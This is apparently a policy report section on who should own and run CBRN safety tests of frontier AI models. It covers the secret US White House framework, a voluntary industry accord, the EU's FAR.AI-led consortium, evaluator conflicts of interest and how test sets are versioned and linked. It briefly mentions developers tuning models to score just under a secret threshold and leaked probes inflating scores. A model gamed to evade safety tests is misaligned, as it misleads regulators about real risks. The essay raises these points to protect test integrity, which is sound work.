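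Officials finished the framework by their deadline at the start of August. The finished version still tests models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. The administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

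In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), more than two dozen organisations, from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to publish the framework. They argued that a review that could lead the government to restrict public access to a model needs public oversight, and that Congress needs to see the rules before it writes its own. They also thought that sharing the rules with only the largest companies could entrench those companies. In Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared the framework to bank supervision, where outside auditors have to know what counts as a violation. Another non-profit, Protect Democracy, has sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act.

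The White House didn't answer repeated requests for comment from CBS News, but there are good reasons to keep the questions and pass marks secret. A developer that knows the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and a foreign government could learn what American testers can detect. The coalition accepts that the government may withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security, but it also wants the "standards" disclosed, which could include the thresholds.

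Neither reason justifies hiding who makes the decisions, what happens after a bad result or how many models the government has reviewed. The companies that saw a draft also have the most reason to tailor their models to it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even say whether they took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said so. The government should publish the framework without the benchmark, and any later scheme for CBRN tests should do the same by default.

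### What has changed since September

The White House doesn't appear to have published the framework since then, but it has made a separate deal with the industry, a one-page voluntary accord that six companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says the companies promised to have internal controls in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, to have an internal team check those controls, and to undergo an outside audit. At a meeting on 3 December, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

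Unlike the June order, the accord covers biology and chemistry, but it doesn't set up shared testing. If six companies each hire a different auditor with its own method, the results won't be comparable. The administration could easily fix this by asking all the auditors to include one common set of probes.

CAISSI has meanwhile moved closer to the president. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing a report by The Information, described a plan in October to move three of its senior officials to the White House. ABC News, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that by November officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that politicians could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think it might gain influence and money, which it badly needs.

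Both sides may be right. An administration determined to lead the world in AI now supervises the people who might have to report that a leading American model is unsafe. This is a danger for CBRN testing, and the conflict of interest is much like that of a developer testing its own product. In La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a longer version of the same story, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice says the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. Nuclear tests often are such a matter. But a fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish at least the outcome of each review would protect the centre without revealing any test questions.

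### The European contract

The European Union has more power over developers but started work on the tests later. In February 2026, the European Commission's AI Office chose FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, to lead a three-year project on CBRN risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) identifies the contract as Lot 1 of tender EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032. The other consortium members are SecureBio and SaferAI, which models AI risks. The subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp, which builds evaluations.

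The consortium will hold workshops to develop threat models and set thresholds, fit existing evaluations into a common framework, test models adversarially and brief the Commission on new developments. The tender text copied in AuftragSelect's *artificial intelligence act*, a German listing of public contracts, also calls for new evaluation tools "private to the Commission", a standard reporting template, and red-teaming and uplift studies on demand. If the Commission runs those private tools on every major developer's models, testing will be centralised in the full sense.

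Some tests in the package will be less private, because SecureBio (2026) plans to include established ones such as its Virology Capabilities Test, and developers already report scores on versions of that test. Reusing it is quick and makes results comparable with earlier ones, but developers can prepare their models for a test they already have. SecureBio will also write new biological tests, compare models with human experts, and build software to run the evaluations consistently.

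The Commission's powers over general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act became enforceable on 2 August 2026, and no other holder in the table has comparable powers. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model through an API or to its source code. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

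These powers make secret tests harder to use. A company facing a large fine for failing a private test would reasonably ask to see the questions, and a court might agree. The Commission could let an independent expert examine the disputed questions under a confidentiality agreement, or use the private test only to decide where to investigate and base any penalty on other evidence. Developers may also share less with an organisation that can fine them. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, but might have hesitated if the institute had been a regulator.

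The project's other weakness is nuclear expertise. The Commission has no weapons designers, and France, the only member state with nuclear weapons, is unlikely to lend its designers to a contractor, so the project's nuclear tests will probably rely on unclassified knowledge.

### What the industry and non-profits contribute

The Frontier Model Forum's members own most of the leading models, so it could in theory run a common test now, but it concentrates on common ideas instead. Its *AI-Bio Workstream* aims for a shared understanding of threat models, evaluations and safeguards, and for common approaches to setting danger thresholds. The workstream's list of recent publications contains only the taxonomy and the reporting tiers, both more than a year old, though the Forum may do more in private. The Forum's AI Safety Fund paid for the ARES red-teaming tool, but the Forum leaves the testing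 itself to others.

MLCommons has a standard set of prompts, which the Forum lacks, but only some of them concern weapons. SecureBio comes closest to running a common test. It gave the same *BioTIER* prompts to 52 models, but those prompts cover only biology.

None of these organisations appears to run a common test of all four CBRN fields across the leading developers. The international network has published guidance on methods, and NTI's working group bars its members from exchanging prompts, so neither provides such a test.

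Several organisations sharing the work would be better than a single owner. Non-profits could write and maintain the biology and chemistry probes, which depend more on specialist knowledge than on classified information. Government centres could run them, preferably in the kind of enclave CAISSI is studying with OpenMined, and add their own classified tests for nuclear misuse. Regulators would receive the results and act on them. But more organisations would handle dangerous material, and each could blame another if nobody followed up a fault. One of them would need clear responsibility for telling developers about faults.

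### The same experts keep turning up

Whoever owns the tests will probably hire the same organisations. SecureBio has built tests for Anthropic and helped build ARES with industry funding. It describes the European contract as its second major government award for biological evaluations, after one from CAISI's predecessor. Nemesys Insights audited Nova Premier for Amazon, co-wrote the bacterial benchmark and now advises the Commission's consortium. GovAI has proposed a common standard for safeguards and is doing threat modelling for the same consortium.

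A firm that works in both Washington and Brussels can use the same definitions and human baselines in both, which makes the results easier to compare. The firm also learns from each model it tests, and a developer might avoid two nearly identical tests.

The obvious conflict of interest is financial. An evaluator that hopes for more work from a developer has a reason to be lenient when a government later asks about that developer's model. It also has a reason to recommend its own tests. Nothing suggests that SecureBio or Nemesys has skewed a result, and *BioTIER* gives some of the leading companies embarrassing scores. But readers shouldn't have to rely on the firms' honesty, especially when most of the evidence is secret.

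A shared mistake may be the greater risk. If CAISSI and the Commission had also used the faulty SecureBio test that Anthropic plans to retire, they would have repeated the company's error instead of catching it. Confidentiality may also prevent an expert who learns of a weakness while working for one client from mentioning it to the next.

Barring anyone who has worked for a developer would leave very few people to hire. More practical rules would be:

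- Evaluators publish a list of their clients in the field, with the rough share of income from each, and stay out of decisions about a developer that has paid them in the past two years.
- The people who write a probe don't check its answer key. In the European consortium, for instance, SecureBio shouldn't be the only reviewer of tests it wrote.
- The holder buys about a fifth of its probes from people outside the usual circle, such as industrial chemists, hospital microbiologists or retired weapons inspectors, and reports those results separately.

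The third rule takes the most work, because newcomers need training and will write some bad questions. It is also the only one that could reveal a blind spot. If models look much safer on the regular experts' questions than on the newcomers', and the difference remains after checking for faulty questions, the regular experts have probably missed something.

### Keeping a test set usable

Any shared test becomes less useful over time as questions leak, models improve and people find mistakes in the answer key. Before the first test, the holder needs a routine for revising the questions and answers, because a rule invented after a bad result will look like an attempt to change that result.

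Every published score should carry the test's version number. Suppose version 1.0 has 600 probes. If the body running the test corrects three answer keys, it issues version 1.1 and marks the saved answers again. If it replaces enough probes to change the difficulty, it issues version 2.0 and warns readers not to compare its scores directly with earlier ones. It keeps an unchanged copy of each version and a log of who has seen each probe and when.

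Saved answers to a CBRN test are themselves dangerous, so the holder can't simply keep everything. It could store the answers encrypted until the next major version, then delete them and keep only the pass or fail result for each probe. After that, it could correct an old score only by running the model again, if anyone still operates it.

#### When to replace a probe

The holder should retire a probe from scored tests as soon as a developer receives it in readable form, unless the holder has good reason to believe the developer kept no copy. It should also retire a capability question once every strong model gets it right or an ordinary search clearly answers it. The holder keeps any hazardous retired probe locked up or destroys it.

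Safeguard probes need a different rule for saturation. A prompt that every model refuses doesn't help rank models, but it can still reveal a broken filter. The holder should therefore keep some of these prompts and leave them out of the headline score.

#### Linking old scores to new ones

A new set is rarely exactly as hard as the one it replaces. To link them, the holder runs both sets on the same models, ideally on the same days and with the same settings. Suppose the bakers' federation does this with ten chatbots. On the old set, their failure rates average 20%, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far apart they are) of 10 points. On the new set, the average is 26% and the standard deviation 12 points. A simple method called linear equating treats a chatbot that is equally far from the average, measured in standard deviations, as equally safe on both. An old score of 12% then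 corresponds to:

26 + (12 / 10) × (12 − 20) = 16.4%

If next year's chatbot fails on 15% of the new set, it is slightly safer than the chatbot that failed on 12% of the old one, though it would look less safe without the link between the two sets.

Ten chatbots give only a rough link, so a difference of one or two points, like this one, could easily be noise. The link is also unreliable for scores far outside the range of those ten chatbots' scores. Leaks are a greater danger because if some of the chatbots had trained on leaked probes from the old set, they would do unusually well on it, and the new set would seem harder than it is. Every later chatbot would then get too much credit. The federation should leave those chatbots out or, if it can't tell which they are, use only chatbots that predate the leak.

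Keeping some of the old probes in the new set costs less than running both full sets once, but a precise answer requires many shared probes. With 120 shared probes and a failure rate of 15%, the 95% margin of error for one model is about 6 percentage points either way, so running both full sets once is worth the expense.

#### Reporting incidents and common faults

An incident is anything that exposes test content to the wrong people or makes a published score wrong. The holder should stop using the affected probes at once, record what happened, tell every developer whose score may change, and then put a warning on the published results. The public notice gives the version, the number of probes and the effect on scores, but never the probes. If a hazardous rubric has leaked, the holder tells the responsible security agency first and agrees with it on what to publish.

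The programme also needs a rule for faults in the models, because a holder that tests many companies' models may be the only one to notice a shared weakness. A workable rule would be that if models from two developers fail in the same way, the holder warns every developer in the programme on the same day. One failure would be enough if the likely cause is something other developers also use, such as a filter that several companies buy from the same supplier. Warning one company first would give it an advantage over its competitors and leave their users exposed for longer.

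The warning describes the type of fault, how serious it is and a harmless example. Each developer separately receives whatever details of its own failures are safe to share, with a date for a retest on probes it hasn't seen. The holder should also send the warning to small and open-source developers, even if they don't take part in the tests. Details of a fault in a downloadable model may have to stay private for much longer.

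Evaluators' contracts have to permit all this from the start. Otherwise, a firm that finds the fault while working for one developer might need that developer's permission to warn the other developers.
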